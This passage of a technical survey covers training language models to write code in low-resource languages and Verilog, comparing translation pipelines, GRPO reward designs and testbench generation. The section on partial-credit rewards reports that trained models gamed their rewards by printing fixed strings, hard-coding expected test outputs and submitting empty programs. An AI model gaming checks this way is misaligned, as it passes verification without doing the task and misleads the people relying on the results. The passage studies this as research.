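| 1B, Racket | 7.0% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 18.1% |
| 7B, R | 29.6% | 32.1% | 30.9% | 26.4% |
| 7B, Racket | 20.4% | 22.5% | 24.6% | 31.7% |
| 33B, R | 30.2% | 36.5% | 38.3% | 25.3% |
| 33B, Racket | 32.5% | 36.3% | 36.2% | 28.0% |

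The smallest model gained much more from fine-tuning, especially in Racket. The largest model gained from examples in the prompt but got worse after fine-tuning in both languages. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that the datasets are too small to update so many weights usefully.

Cassano and colleagues' results count against that explanation. They fine-tuned the base version of the same 33-billion-parameter model on the same Racket data, and its pass@1 rose from 23.3% to 36.6%. The instruction-following version started at 32.5%, so it may have had less room to improve and more existing ability to lose, though differences in training settings could also have contributed. Either way, a developer whose model already follows instructions well should try examples in the prompt first, since this takes almost no effort.

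Some of the gain in R may have come from the model learning the benchmark's conventions from the examples, rather than getting better at R. In one problem, the 33-billion-parameter model had to rescale a list of numbers. It got the arithmetic right but failed the tests because it returned a vector instead of a list. With two translations in the prompt, it returned a list and passed. R programmers normally keep a series of numbers in a vector, but the benchmark requires a list because the Python original did.

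Prompts can include more than examples. *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* compares retrieved reference material, agents, tool calling and feedback on earlier attempts, and reports that tool calling was particularly effective.

### Training a better translator

MultiPL-T used a general code model as its translator, and a better translator would succeed on more of the hard functions. *CodePivot* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model specifically for translation. Its ten languages give 90 possible translation directions, most of which have hardly any matching programs to learn from. *CodePivot* trains only on translation from Python into the other nine languages, including Haskell, Perl and Rust, and uses Python as a pivot to link them.

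Li and colleagues' tests require no handwritten answers because a model generates inputs for a Python program, and the program's own outputs become the expected results. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, then translated the programs. Li and colleagues kept the roughly 2,000 translations per language that passed the tests. They used these for SFT of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, then ran GRPO on another 800 tasks per language.

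They also changed the reward. If x is the share of tests that a program passes, the program earns

reward = (1 − λ^(−x)) / (1 − λ^(−1)), with λ > 1,

plus a fixed amount for correct formatting. The curve is steep at first and then flattens. With λ = 10, for example, passing a fifth of the tests earns 0.41 and passing half earns 0.76. Li and colleagues reason that a program which passes some tests probably has the main logic right and needs only small repairs, so the hard step is getting from no tests to some. Partial credit also lets GRPO learn from a group in which no program is fully correct, as long as some pass more tests than others.

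| Training | Average pass@1 from Python into nine languages | Into Haskell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| SFT | 52.0% | 23.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO with reward only for passing every test | 60.6% | 28.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO with reward proportional to tests passed | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO with the curved reward | 64.7% | 35.3% |

The curved reward helped most in Haskell, where the model was weakest, but the proportional reward did better in Rust. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the larger models tested, averaged 59.3%.

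The jump from SFT probably overstates how much the model learnt about the languages. Claude Sonnet 4 can surely write C++ well, yet it scored only 20% when translating from Python into C++, while the small model reached 57% after imitating Claude's successful translations. The programs exchange data in a fixed JSON format, and the small model may have learnt to handle that format during SFT. The gains from GRPO are easier to trust because all the versions compared there had already been through SFT.

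Training on translations from Python also improved translation between other languages. Pass@1 for translation into Haskell from the eight other languages rose from zero to between 29% and 43%. In a separate comparison, a model fine-tuned on 20,000 pairs that all started from Python averaged 53.9% on translations from other languages, while one fine-tuned on 160,000 pairs in every direction averaged 48.0%. Li and colleagues had made the larger set by recombining the same programs, so it contained no new code.

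Li and colleagues did not test whether their model also writes better Haskell from an English description. For now, its clearest use for a language with little public code is as the translation step in a pipeline like MultiPL-T.

### Building a dataset for Q

Q is a terse language for querying kdb+, a database that banks and trading firms use for market data. It had no benchmark or set of solved problems until a team from the bank Morgan Stanley and the AI company Prime Intellect built both. *Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team started with programming puzzles from LeetCode that came with Python solutions and tests, then had Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model, translate them into Q.

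At first the model wrote each solution and its tests together. The number of solved problems rose quickly, but the team read the programs and found that many of the tests were trivial or fitted to the model's own answer, so wrong programs passed. The team then generated solutions and tests from separate prompts and required each solution to pass several tests. Far fewer solutions passed, but the dataset was much better. MultiPL-T had avoided this problem by using a fixed program to translate its tests from Python.

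The dataset then grew in a loop. The model had up to eight attempts at each problem, with the most similar solved problem in the prompt as an example. After every 20 new solutions, the team fine-tuned the model on everything collected so far and moved on to the next batch. When progress eventually stalled, the team pretrained the model on about 1.6 million tokens of public Q code and documentation. The model then began solving new problems again before progress levelled off for good.

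Natural code helped Qwen, although it had done little for StarCoderBase. This is probably because StarCoderBase had already been trained on the same files, while much of the Q material was likely new to Qwen.

The team manually reviewed the problems to remove errors, which left 678, and kept 136 of those for testing. The selection bias affects the benchmark as well as the training data, because both contain only problems that the loop solved. On the test problems, the 32-billion-parameter model rose from about 7% to 59% pass@1 after pretraining, SFT and GRPO. Claude Opus 4, the best general model in the comparison, scored about 30%.

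Help in the prompt again greatly improved a strong model's results. With four attempts, Claude Opus 4 solved 40% of the problems. When it also received a short Q reference, example programs and feedback on its failures, it solved 67%. GPT-4.1 solved 3% with or without this help.

The team acknowledges that its models learnt an unusual style of Q. A typical line of Q selects trades from a table or averages their size by stock, but the training solutions follow the Python originals, with counters and `while` loops. The team had the impression that the models often answered general Q questions better after pretraining alone than after SFT and GRPO, but a benchmark of LeetCode puzzles cannot measure this.

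## Rewards from tests that work in any language

MultiPL-T and the Q team both needed working programs in the target language to train on. RLVR removes that need, but someone still has to write tests that run in the language. Agnostics, a training method that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, removes most of that work too. Its verifier uses only the text a program reads and prints. Almost every general-purpose language can read and print text, so the same tests and verifier can work for all of them.

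### From a Python function to a whole program

Many coding datasets test functions, and a test such as `is_not_prime(10) == True` runs only in Python. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite such tasks as whole programs. One task in MBPP, a set of 974 basic Python exercises, asks for a function that identifies numbers that are not prime. In the rewritten task, the program reads an integer and prints `True` if it is not prime and `False` if it is. The Python tests become pairs of text:

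| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| 2 | False |
| 10 | True |

This OCaml program passes both:

```ocaml
let () =
  let n = read_int () in
  let rec has_divisor d =
    d * d <= n && (n mod d = 0 || has_divisor (d + 1)) in
  print_endline (if has_divisor 2 then "True" else "False")
```

The task description must specify every detail of the output. For example, OCaml's built-in conversion writes `true` in lower case, so a program that used it would fail tests that expect `True`. The rewriting prompt therefore requires explicit conventions, such as four decimal places for fractions and spaces between the numbers in a row. Rewriting MBPP took less than an hour on two GPUs and produced 776 usable problems.

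Most of the training used 5,369 harder problems from Codeforces, which already come with input and output text. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues kept only problems with exactly one correct output for each input, so the verifier never has to handle multiple valid answers.

To add a language, a developer writes a short configuration file. One for Haskell, which was not among their five languages, might look like this:

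```yaml
prompt: Write the program in Haskell.
install: apt-get install -y ghc
filename: Main.hs
compile: ghc -o main Main.hs
execute: ./main
```

The trainer puts the `prompt` line in front of every problem. For Lua and Julia, naming the language and version was enough. The R prompt also includes a short example, because only one of R's ways of reading input works everywhere. For OCaml and Fortran, where the model almost always failed, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues showed some of its broken programs to OpenAI's o3 and asked for advice to include in the prompt. The Fortran advice includes reminders that arrays start at 1 and strings are padded with blanks. Setting up each of these two languages took about an hour. The final evaluation leaves the advice out, so the scores reflect what the model learnt.

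The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on processor use, memory and files. A training run tests over 150,000 programs, and many of them malfunction. The sandbox limits running time, which stops infinite loops, and separately limits compile time, because a Julia macro can expand forever. It also kills any program that prints more than 5 megabytes. Without that limit, a runaway program could print tens of gigabytes in 30 seconds and crash the verifier.

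Training uses GRPO with 32 answers per problem, four problems per step and an all-or-nothing reward. In trials on Lua, using 16 answers per problem gave slightly lower scores, while using 64 gave about the same scores as 32 but took 20 hours instead of 12.

### Results in five languages

The table shows pass@1 on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, a set of 499 contest problems in the same input and output format. Each score after training comes from a separate model trained for that language.

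| Model | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 11% | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 23% | 22% | 15% | 7% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 11% | 9% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 25% | 25% | 19% | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 22% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no extra training | 25% | 22% | 13% | 7% | 3% |

The gains are far larger than the variation between runs, though that variation is noticeable. Two further Lua runs with the same group size and sampling temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%, compared with 23.0% for the published model. The trained models also improved on MultiPL-E, where the task is to write functions, so they had learnt more than the contest format.

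Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the bugs in OCaml programs that each model wrote for 100 problems, five programs per problem. A program could have several kinds of bug. After training, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The share with logic flaws rose from 18% to 25%, probably because a program has to be mostly valid before anyone can judge its algorithm.

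The small models Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not improve with training, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them. Size alone does not explain this, since SmolLM3-3B rose from 1% to 8% in Lua. The Q team found that GRPO usually lowered the pass rates of its 1.5-billion-parameter model, while its larger models improved. Training Qwen3-4B on the easier, rewritten MBPP tasks brought it to 15% in Lua and Julia, well short of what the Codeforces problems achieved, and to 9% in R.

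Training a model for one language can also make it worse at others. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report that after training in Lua, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 10% to 3% in R and from 10% to 6.6% in Julia, but only from 34.3% to 33.0% in Python. Three models from other families mostly held steady or improved. The researchers conclude that specialising in one language does not harm performance in others, although their Qwen3-4B figures suggest otherwise. A team that works in several low-resource languages should test all of them after training for one.

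### Distillation and rejection sampling

A small model can also learn by distillation, which means fine-tuning it on a larger model's answers. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues spent $96 to have Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning, write 1,987 Fortran solutions to the Codeforces problems. Qwen3-4B scored 3% after one or two passes over these solutions and 2% after three. When trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO instead, it scored 15%, higher than the 12% Sonnet 4 itself scored with extended reasoning.

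This is weaker evidence against distillation than it appears. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues do not report discarding solutions that failed the tests, and a teacher that solves 12% of similar problems has probably written many wrong ones. Cassano and colleagues found earlier that the test filter accounted for much of the improvement in MultiPL-T. The experiment shows that a weak teacher's unfiltered answers are poor training data, but not how well filtered answers would work.

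Rejection sampling filters out failing programs, but it needs the model to write working ones by itself. The model improved during the RL run, so it produced 11,400 working Fortran programs, compared with 158 from the untrained model in the same number of attempts. Repeating rejection sampling in rounds, as the Q team did, would provide some of that advantage, but Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues did not test this.

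### The cold start

During a cold start, a model succeeds so rarely that GRPO has almost nothing to learn from. In Fortran, the untrained model succeeded in 0.09% of its attempts, while the success rate over the whole training run averaged 6.64%. If every problem were equally hard, about 3% of groups of 32 attempts would contain a success at the untrained model's rate, and 89% would at the average rate.

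Problems are not equally hard, however. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines how success rates vary from problem to problem. It shows that the slow gains models make over repeated attempts imply many problems with success rates close to zero. To account for this, *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) calculates the chance of a success separately for each problem and then averages. The result is always lower than the equal-difficulty figure, because extra successes on an easy problem add little once its group already contains one. A made-up mixture with the same average success rate shows how large the difference can be:

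| Share of problems | Success rate | Groups of 32 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 15% | 15% | 99% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 15% |
| All | 6.65% | 32% |

The success rate also rose during training, from almost zero to well above the average. The 3% and 89% figures are therefore upper limits, and the 89% could be far too high.

The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will start to learn. It is better to sample some groups before training and count how many contain both successes and failures. Larger groups also help less than they would if all problems were equally hard. Doubling the group size to 64 would reduce the share of groups without a success from 11% to 1% in that case, but only from 68% to 58% in the mixture above.

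At a success rate of 0.09%, training with 128 programs per step produces about one success every nine steps. The Fortran and OCaml rewards stayed at zero for the first several steps before rising. Training could still start partly because GRPO weights a lone success heavily. In a group of 32, a single success has an advantage of +5.57, while each failure has −0.18.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model. The remedy was to start with easier tasks, raise the difficulty gradually and check for mixed groups beforehand.

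Easier tasks help only if they teach the right skill. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found this in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a puzzle in which a model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. At first the model never succeeded, and four RL methods didn't help, including two designed to give feedback on intermediate steps. Ordinary RL worked once half the training puzzles were smaller stars, with five branches of five nodes. But stars with only two branches taught the model to check two branches and stop, and stars with branches of two nodes taught it to look up the answer without searching. The programming equivalent would be easier problems that still need the loops, data structures and input handling of the harder ones.

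### Repairing programs before reinforcement learning

Another way past the cold start is to teach the language by SFT first. This is the approach of Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026), in *Selective Left-Shift*. They trained Qwen3-8B separately for Julia and for Ballerina, a language for network services that hardly appears in pretraining data. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. **Repair.** A model writes a program, and a sandbox runs it. If it does not compile or crashes, the model receives the error message. If it runs but gives a wrong answer, the model receives one failed test with the expected and actual output. It then tries again, up to a set limit. The pipeline keeps only programs that pass all their tests.
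2. **SFT.** Qwen3-8B trains on the verified programs, fewer than 1,000 per language.
3. **GRPO.** The model trains on about 500 problems of suitable difficulty, with eight answers per problem.

This repair loop runs once, before training, and the finished model answers in a single attempt. Coding assistants often run such loops for each request, which makes every answer slower and more expensive.

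The paper is inconsistent about which model repairs the programs. In the method section, Qwen3-8B corrects its own programs, but in the description of the data, Claude Code or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote the solutions. The cost breakdown includes charges for Claude Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B, which supports the second account. If that account is right, the SFT stage is distillation with a test filter, and its success suggests that much of the problem with Sonnet 4's Fortran was the lack of such a filter.

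The filter may have been weak, though. The problems came from Stanford Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and the prompt asked the model to write its own tests along with each solution. The Q team had to stop having the model write both because wrong programs passed their tests.

For the third stage, Samaraweera and colleagues used the Elo ratings that Codeforces gives its problems, where a higher number means a harder problem. They found the rating at which the model's test results began to drop and chose problems rated from that point to 400 points above it. The Codeforces problems they used had ratings of at most 1,300.

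| Qwen3-8B | Julia, MultiPL-E | Julia, Ag-LiveCodeBench-X | Ballerina, MultiPL-E | Ballerina, Ag-LiveCodeBench-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.0% | 9% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| After SFT | 57.9% | 18.8% | 56.0% | 9.9% |
| After SFT and GRPO | 68.6% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| Agnostics | 61% | 25% | – | – |

Some of these figures conflict with others in the paper. For Julia on MultiPL-E, the text also gives a starting score of 28.3%, and the error analysis gives a final score of 63.5%. The lead over Agnostics on that benchmark could therefore be from 2.5 to 7.6 points, but the 14-point lead on the harder benchmark is clearer. In Ballerina, GRPO more than doubled the score on contest problems but lowered it by 6 points on the simple ones.

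SFT cut the share of Julia programs on MultiPL-E with syntax or compilation errors from 45.9% to 0.6%. The share with wrong outputs rose from 2.5% to 27.7%, since programs that had previously failed to compile now ran, and GRPO reduced this only to 26.4%. About a third of the OCaml programs from Agnostics still had syntax errors after RL alone. The comparison is rough because the languages and problems differ, but teaching syntax by example looks much more efficient than having the model discover it through RL.

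The results of GRPO depended heavily on the choice of problems. When Samaraweera and colleagues followed SFT with GRPO on 500 problems of random difficulty, rated from 800 to 2,200, the Julia model reached 52.2% instead of 68.6%. It had reached 57.9% with SFT alone, so GRPO on badly chosen problems appears to have made the model worse.

In another experiment, they left out SFT and used the random problems. Rewards became much more erratic, especially on problems rated above 1,400. But the experiment changed both the use of SFT and the choice of problems, and they report no pass@1 for it, so it doesn't show how much SFT alone contributed.

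Samaraweera and colleagues spent about $54 on the whole process, compared with the $320 they estimate for Agnostics. They used roughly 1,500 examples and problems, while Agnostics used 5,369. About $32 went to Sonnet and $19 to 45 hours on a GPU that rents for $0.42 an hour. The Agnostics estimate assumes 104 GPU-hours at $3.08 each. Much of the saving therefore comes from cheaper hardware, which was sufficient because they trained small add-on layers for a compressed model instead of updating all its weights.

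### Whether to reward partly correct programs

Samaraweera and colleagues reward programs that pass only some tests, whereas Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried partial credit and dropped it. In their main experiment, a Lua program received a reward of 0.2 if it finished without an error but printed the wrong output. A model that rarely solves a problem can then get more reward from a trivial program than from trying to solve it. At a success rate of 1%, full solutions earn an average of 0.01 per attempt, while a program that just prints "0" earns 0.2 every time.

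The models learned this shortcut, and many printed a fixed string described as a "draft" answer. In two runs with partial credit, the models solved 13.3% and 15.6% of held-out Codeforces problems, compared with 24.8% under the all-or-nothing reward. On Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, but the difference from the all-or-nothing reward was close to the ordinary variation between runs, so the harm is clear only on Codeforces. Rewards for passing the tests shown in the prompt also failed, because models hard-coded the expected answers. Other models earned credit for error-free code by submitting empty programs.

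The reward in *Selective Left-Shift* is the share of tests passed, plus a smaller amount for code that compiles or comes close. To prevent abuse, Samaraweera and colleagues discard any group in which no program passes every test, so the model learns nothing from a group of programs that all print "0". Partial credit still has an effect in the remaining groups. For example, if four programs pass all, half, none and none of the tests, their advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, ignoring the credit for compiling. An all-or-nothing reward would give +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. Partial credit therefore makes the model slightly more likely to write the half-right program, instead of less likely.

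However, developers usually add partial credit to get a signal from groups without a full success, and Samaraweera and colleagues discard those groups. SFT must therefore have been the main reason the model overcame the cold start. Samaraweera and colleagues did not test an all-or-nothing reward in the same pipeline, so it isn't clear that partial credit helped.

The best controlled evidence comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on contest-style problems, with either an all-or-nothing reward or the share of tests passed. The share reward often led to faster early improvement, but final pass@1 was about the same as with the all-or-nothing reward for two models and lower for the third (44.2% against 46.4%). Using the share reward for the first third of training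 and then switching to all-or-nothing made no real difference.

To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which none of the sampled programs passed every test. One small update with the share reward hardly changed the likelihood of a known correct solution. One brute-force program passed 84% of its tests before running out of time, so it earned more than a program with the right method and a small mistake. According to a model judge's labels, in 57% of the problems the reward encouraged a program that took a wrong approach and discouraged one that needed only a minor repair. These results support discarding groups in which no program passes every test.

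Tests also differ in how much they reveal. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a test easy if over 80% of the model's programs pass it. For 53% of the problems in one dataset, more than 90% of the tests were easy, so a reward based on the share of tests passed mostly measures success on easy ones. They gave easy tests less weight and added a separate reward for passing every test, which raised pass@1 by up to 8.8 points.

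Researchers disagree about how much to reward code that passes only some of the tests. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests passed before the first failure, so code that passes the first half and then fails earns 0.25. *CodePivot* uses a curved reward that would give 0.76 for passing half the tests, and this reward outperformed an all-or-nothing one.

The tasks may explain the difference. *CodePivot* trains a model to translate Python programs, so the model can reuse the original algorithm, whereas a model solving a contest problem has to find its own and may get it wrong. If this explains the difference, partial credit is safer for translating into a low-resource language than for solving problems in it.

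Developers should track full successes separately from whatever reward they use. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model trained on Dafny received credit for programs that built but could not be proved correct. Its average reward rose quickly, but according to the paper, this alone does not show that the model got better at writing verified programs.

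### What input and output cannot express

Input-output tests suit contest problems because those problems need little beyond the core language. People often choose a low-resource language for its libraries or for specialized work, and these tests can miss both. Ballerina is built for network services, yet the Ballerina model trained on puzzles that read a few numbers and print a result. The Q team's puzzles likewise left out database queries. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues note that their sandbox could also run programs that use files or a network, but someone would have to write those problems and tests.

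The tests also don't measure how a program represents its data. An OCaml programmer might define a type that makes invalid values impossible, so that the compiler catches mistakes in other parts of the project. A program that passes everything as strings can print the same output and earn the same reward. Other programmers rely on a library's types, but a program that communicates only through text has no typed interface to test.

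Tests also don't measure whether code is idiomatic. Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Perish or Flourish?*, ran style checkers on programs that had passed their tests. In OCaml, the share of correct programs with no warnings fell from 61% for GPT-4o to 44% for the newer GPT-5, while the share of tasks solved rose from 36% to 52%. As a result, the share of tasks with a solution that was both correct and free of warnings rose only from 22% to 23%.

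Lang and colleagues interpret this as a form of reward hacking, in which models gain correctness but lose style. But they did not study how either model was trained. Many of the OCaml warnings were about minor matters such as redundant parentheses. The newer model also solved more problems, and these may have needed longer programs, in which more warnings could occur. The Scala results are stronger evidence, because the most common warning was for using `return`, a habit from languages like Java that Scala programmers discourage.

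Tests that supply text input and check the printed output do not work for hardware. A Verilog module receives signals that change over time, often in step with a clock, and its outputs have to be right at each moment. Whoever writes the test has to decide which signals to send, when to send them and when to check the result, and much of this depends on the module's connections and timing.

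## Building testbenches for Verilog

A Verilog module describes gates, wires and storage that all operate at the same time. This small module watches an 8-bit number `x` and has two outputs:

```verilog
module monitor(
  input clk, input rst, input [7:0] x,
  output reg [7:0] peak,  // largest x since the last reset
  output odd              // 1 if x has an odd number of 1 bits
);
  always @(posedge clk)
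    if (rst) peak <= 0;
    else if (x > peak) peak <= x;

  assign odd = ^x;
endmodule
```

The clock signal `clk` switches between 0 and 1 at a steady rate, and `posedge clk` is the moment it rises. The stored value `peak` can change only then, whereas `odd` is plain wiring and follows `x` at once. If `x` is 7, 9 and 4 in the three cycles after a reset, the outputs should be:

| Cycle | `x` | `odd`, as soon as `x` changes | `peak`, after the clock rises |
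|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

A testbench that reads `peak` just before the clock rises gets the old value and rejects a correct module. One that reads both outputs only after the clock rises cannot distinguish this module from a faulty one in which `odd` also updates only when the clock rises. Timing also matters for resets, because some designs reset at the next clock edge and others immediately. A testbench can distinguish these designs only if it raises the reset signal between edges.

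Expert-written testbenches can also have timing errors. *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports one in VerilogEval, a standard benchmark of 156 problems. The benchmark's testbenches changed the inputs and checked the outputs on the same clock edge. The simulator could do either first, so some correct designs failed. Adding a delay of one time unit fixed the problem.

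Most public Verilog has no testbench, and many existing testbenches check very little. *NotSoTiny* (2025) examined testbenches from Tiny Tapeout, a scheme that puts many small designs on one chip. Between 95% and 97% of the model-written modules that compiled also passed, but only about 26% of the testbenches both contained more than one explicit check and exercised at least 80% of the design. Training on Verilog feedback therefore requires building the tests first.

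### Having a model write the testbench

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from Verification*, used GPT-4o for this. Their method, VeriPrefer, starts with 8,291 modules of more than 50 lines, each with a specification that a model wrote from the code. GPT-4o then works through four stages:

1. **Analyze.** From the specification alone, it picks up to three important functions and five test cases.
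2. **Draft.** It writes a testbench that runs these cases and logs each result. If the testbench does not compile, it receives the error message and tries again.
3. **Improve.** A simulator reports which lines of the original module the tests ran. If too few did, GPT-4o changes the tests to reach more.
4. **Rectify.** The testbench runs on the original module. Where the expected and actual outputs differ, GPT-4o changes the expectation to match the module.

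This produced 6,704 testbenches that the original modules passed. The rectify stage catches mistakes such as expecting `peak` to be 4 in the third cycle. But if the original module had mistakenly used `x < peak`, its `peak` would have stayed at 0, and GPT-4o would have changed the expected value to 0.

The pipeline also never checks that a testbench rejects faulty designs. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) points out that a testbench can compile, pass the correct design and still accept broken ones. Line coverage does not reveal this flaw, because a test can run a line without checking its result.

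To build preference pairs, Wang, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 86,672 examples, then had it write two designs for each specification. If both compiled, the one that passed more test cases became the chosen answer. This gave 1,782 to 2,267 pairs for each of six models, which were then trained on them with DPO. On the newer versions of VerilogEval and RTLLM, a benchmark of 50 designs, pass@1 rose by 0.2 to 2.7 points. These gains are small, since one RTLLM problem is worth 2 points.

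In further experiments with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, SFT on the designs that passed their testbenches left pass@1 almost unchanged. Adding pairs in which the rejected design did not compile made DPO worse, perhaps because the model already wrote valid Verilog over 90% of the time and had little to learn from such pairs.

The benefit of the testbench itself is less clear. When Wang, Yao and colleagues chose the preferred design by its textual similarity to the original module, pass@1 on RTLLM was 52.6%, compared with 52.4% for testbench pairs. The testbench pairs gave better results on VerilogEval, by about one point, and on both benchmarks when the model had five attempts, even though there were fewer than half as many of them.

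### Adding structure and repair to the reward

VeriReason, by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), uses GRPO and writes broader tests. The team started with 26,500 specifications and designs from an existing dataset and had GPT-4.1 check whether each pair matched, rewriting the code when it did not. They then generated a testbench with at least 100 sets of input values for each specification. During training, a design counts as correct only if its outputs match the reference for every set. The reward has three levels:

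- 2.0 for a correct design;
- between 0.1 and 1.1 for a design that parses but fails, depending on how closely its structure resembles the reference;
- 0 for a design that does not parse.

The middle level gives partial credit for structure, which can be a poor predictor of behaviour. A version of `monitor` with `x < peak` scores close to 1.1 because it differs from the reference by only one symbol, even though its `peak` output is useless. A design with an equally small mistake but a different structure scores lower.

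Before training, the team sampled eight designs per problem and dropped problems where the rewards were nearly all low, nearly all high or almost identical. This left 1,892 problems. The table shows pass@1 on VerilogEval's human-written specifications.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 8.2% | 17.8% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 21.3% | 31.3% | 33.2% |
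| Qwen2.5, 7B | 23.9% | 43.4% | 47.9% |
| CodeLlama, 7B | 18.8% | 23.2% | 27.5% |

GRPO added between 1.9 and 5.7 points. Wang, Sun and colleagues did not test GRPO without the credit for structure, so the results don't show whether that credit helped.

*VERIRL* (Teng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model instead of running the testbench during reinforcement learning. For each of the dataset's 53,000 problems, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the description and wrote 5 to 10 testbenches. A model then wrote ten designs per problem, and each design was scored by the share of testbenches it passed. Most scores were at or near zero, which left few useful comparisons.

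For any design that scored below 0.2, the model received the compiler errors or test failures and attempted repairs, whose average score replaced the original. One design, for example, reset immediately when the specification called for a reset at the clock edge, and it passed 3 of 10 tests. The repaired version passed all 10. Repeating this process increased the number of preference pairs from 65,000 to 240,000.

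The new scores measure how easy a design is to fix, not whether it works. For example, a design that fails every test but has repairs scoring 1.0 and 0.7 would receive 0.85. A chosen answer must score above 0.8, so the reward model could learn to favour a design that does not work.

During reinforcement learning, the method also gives each answer a weight based on how its reward and probability compare with the average, so that rare good answers count for more. Without rescoring or weighting, pass@1 on VerilogEval was 53.2%. Rescoring alone raised it to 65.3%, weighting alone to 64.7%, and both together to 69.3%.

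### Learning from one correct output

All three methods give a module a single score, although one output can be right while another is wrong. *QiMeng-SALV* compares the outputs separately. Suppose a model writes two versions of `monitor`:

| | Code for `peak` | Code for `odd` |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | `x < peak` (wrong) | `^x` (right) |
| Version B | `x > peak` (right) | `&x` (wrong) |

Neither module works, so an all-or-nothing reward gives both zero and cannot teach the model which output each one gets right.

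VeriPrefer's rule might still produce a pair. If six test cases check `odd` and four check `peak`, version A passes six and version B passes four, so A becomes the chosen answer. DPO then raises the probability of all of A relative to all of B. The model learns to write the correct `^x`, but it also learns to prefer the incorrect `x < peak` to `x > peak`.

With signal-level preferences, the model learns to write a working module from two broken ones. Version A is the chosen answer for `odd` and version B for `peak`, and each comparison covers only the lines that produce that signal.

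*QiMeng-SALV* (2025) does this in three steps. It runs each generated module and a reference module on the same random inputs and marks an output as correct if it matches every time. For an output that is right in one module and wrong in another, it traces which other signals the output depends on and extracts the code that produces them. The DPO loss then adds up log-probabilities over those tokens alone:

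loss = −log S( β · Σ log(π/π₀) over the signal's code in A − β · Σ log(π/π₀) over its code in B ).

The method relies on different outputs having mostly separate code, which is more common in Verilog than in ordinary programs. In a controller where every output depends on the same stored state, the extracted code may be most of the module, in which case the method offers little advantage over ordinary DPO.

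The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 135,000 modules from GitHub and sampled five designs for each description. They then trained on pairs whose chosen modules were all fully correct (263,000 pairs), all partly correct (110,000 pairs), or a mix of the two. The table shows pass@1 on RTLLM.

| Chosen modules in the pairs | Code used in the loss | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
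| No DPO | – | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Fully correct | Whole module | 57.4% | 57.1% |
| Partly correct | Whole module | 56.0% | 54.7% |
| Both kinds | Whole module | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| Partly correct | Signal only | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| Both kinds | Signal only | 62.6% | 62.0% |

Adding the partly correct modules lowered the scores slightly with ordinary DPO but gave the best results with signal-level DPO. However, restricting the loss made almost no difference when all the chosen modules were partly correct, which is where it should matter most. The experiment also lacks a version with the restricted loss and only fully correct modules. The improvement may therefore come partly from focusing training on the code that distinguishes a good module from a bad one, and not only from making use of partly correct modules.

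Ordinary DPO on fully correct modules accounts for more than half of *QiMeng-SALV*'s gain over SFT. It also beat VeriPrefer's 52.4% on version 2 of RTLLM, starting from a similar score after SFT. *QiMeng-SALV* had over a hundred times as many pairs as VeriPrefer, which is a simpler explanation for much of its lead than the signal-level loss.

A related method from 2026, *StepPRM-RTL*, scores each reasoning step together with the code edit it produces. This also gives more detailed feedback than scoring the whole module, but it needs a trained model to score the steps.

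### Where the reference comes from

Most of these methods treat an existing module as correct. VeriPrefer uses the original code from its dataset, QiMeng-SALV uses code from GitHub, and VeriReason uses code that GPT-4.1 has checked or rewritten. In VERIRL, GPT-4o-mini writes both the problem description and the tests.

A reference can be wrong for the task even if the circuit works. For example, if a GitHub module resets immediately but a model describes it only as "resets to zero", another model could reasonably write a design that resets at the next clock edge. That design would match the description but fail against the reference, so training would penalize a correct answer.

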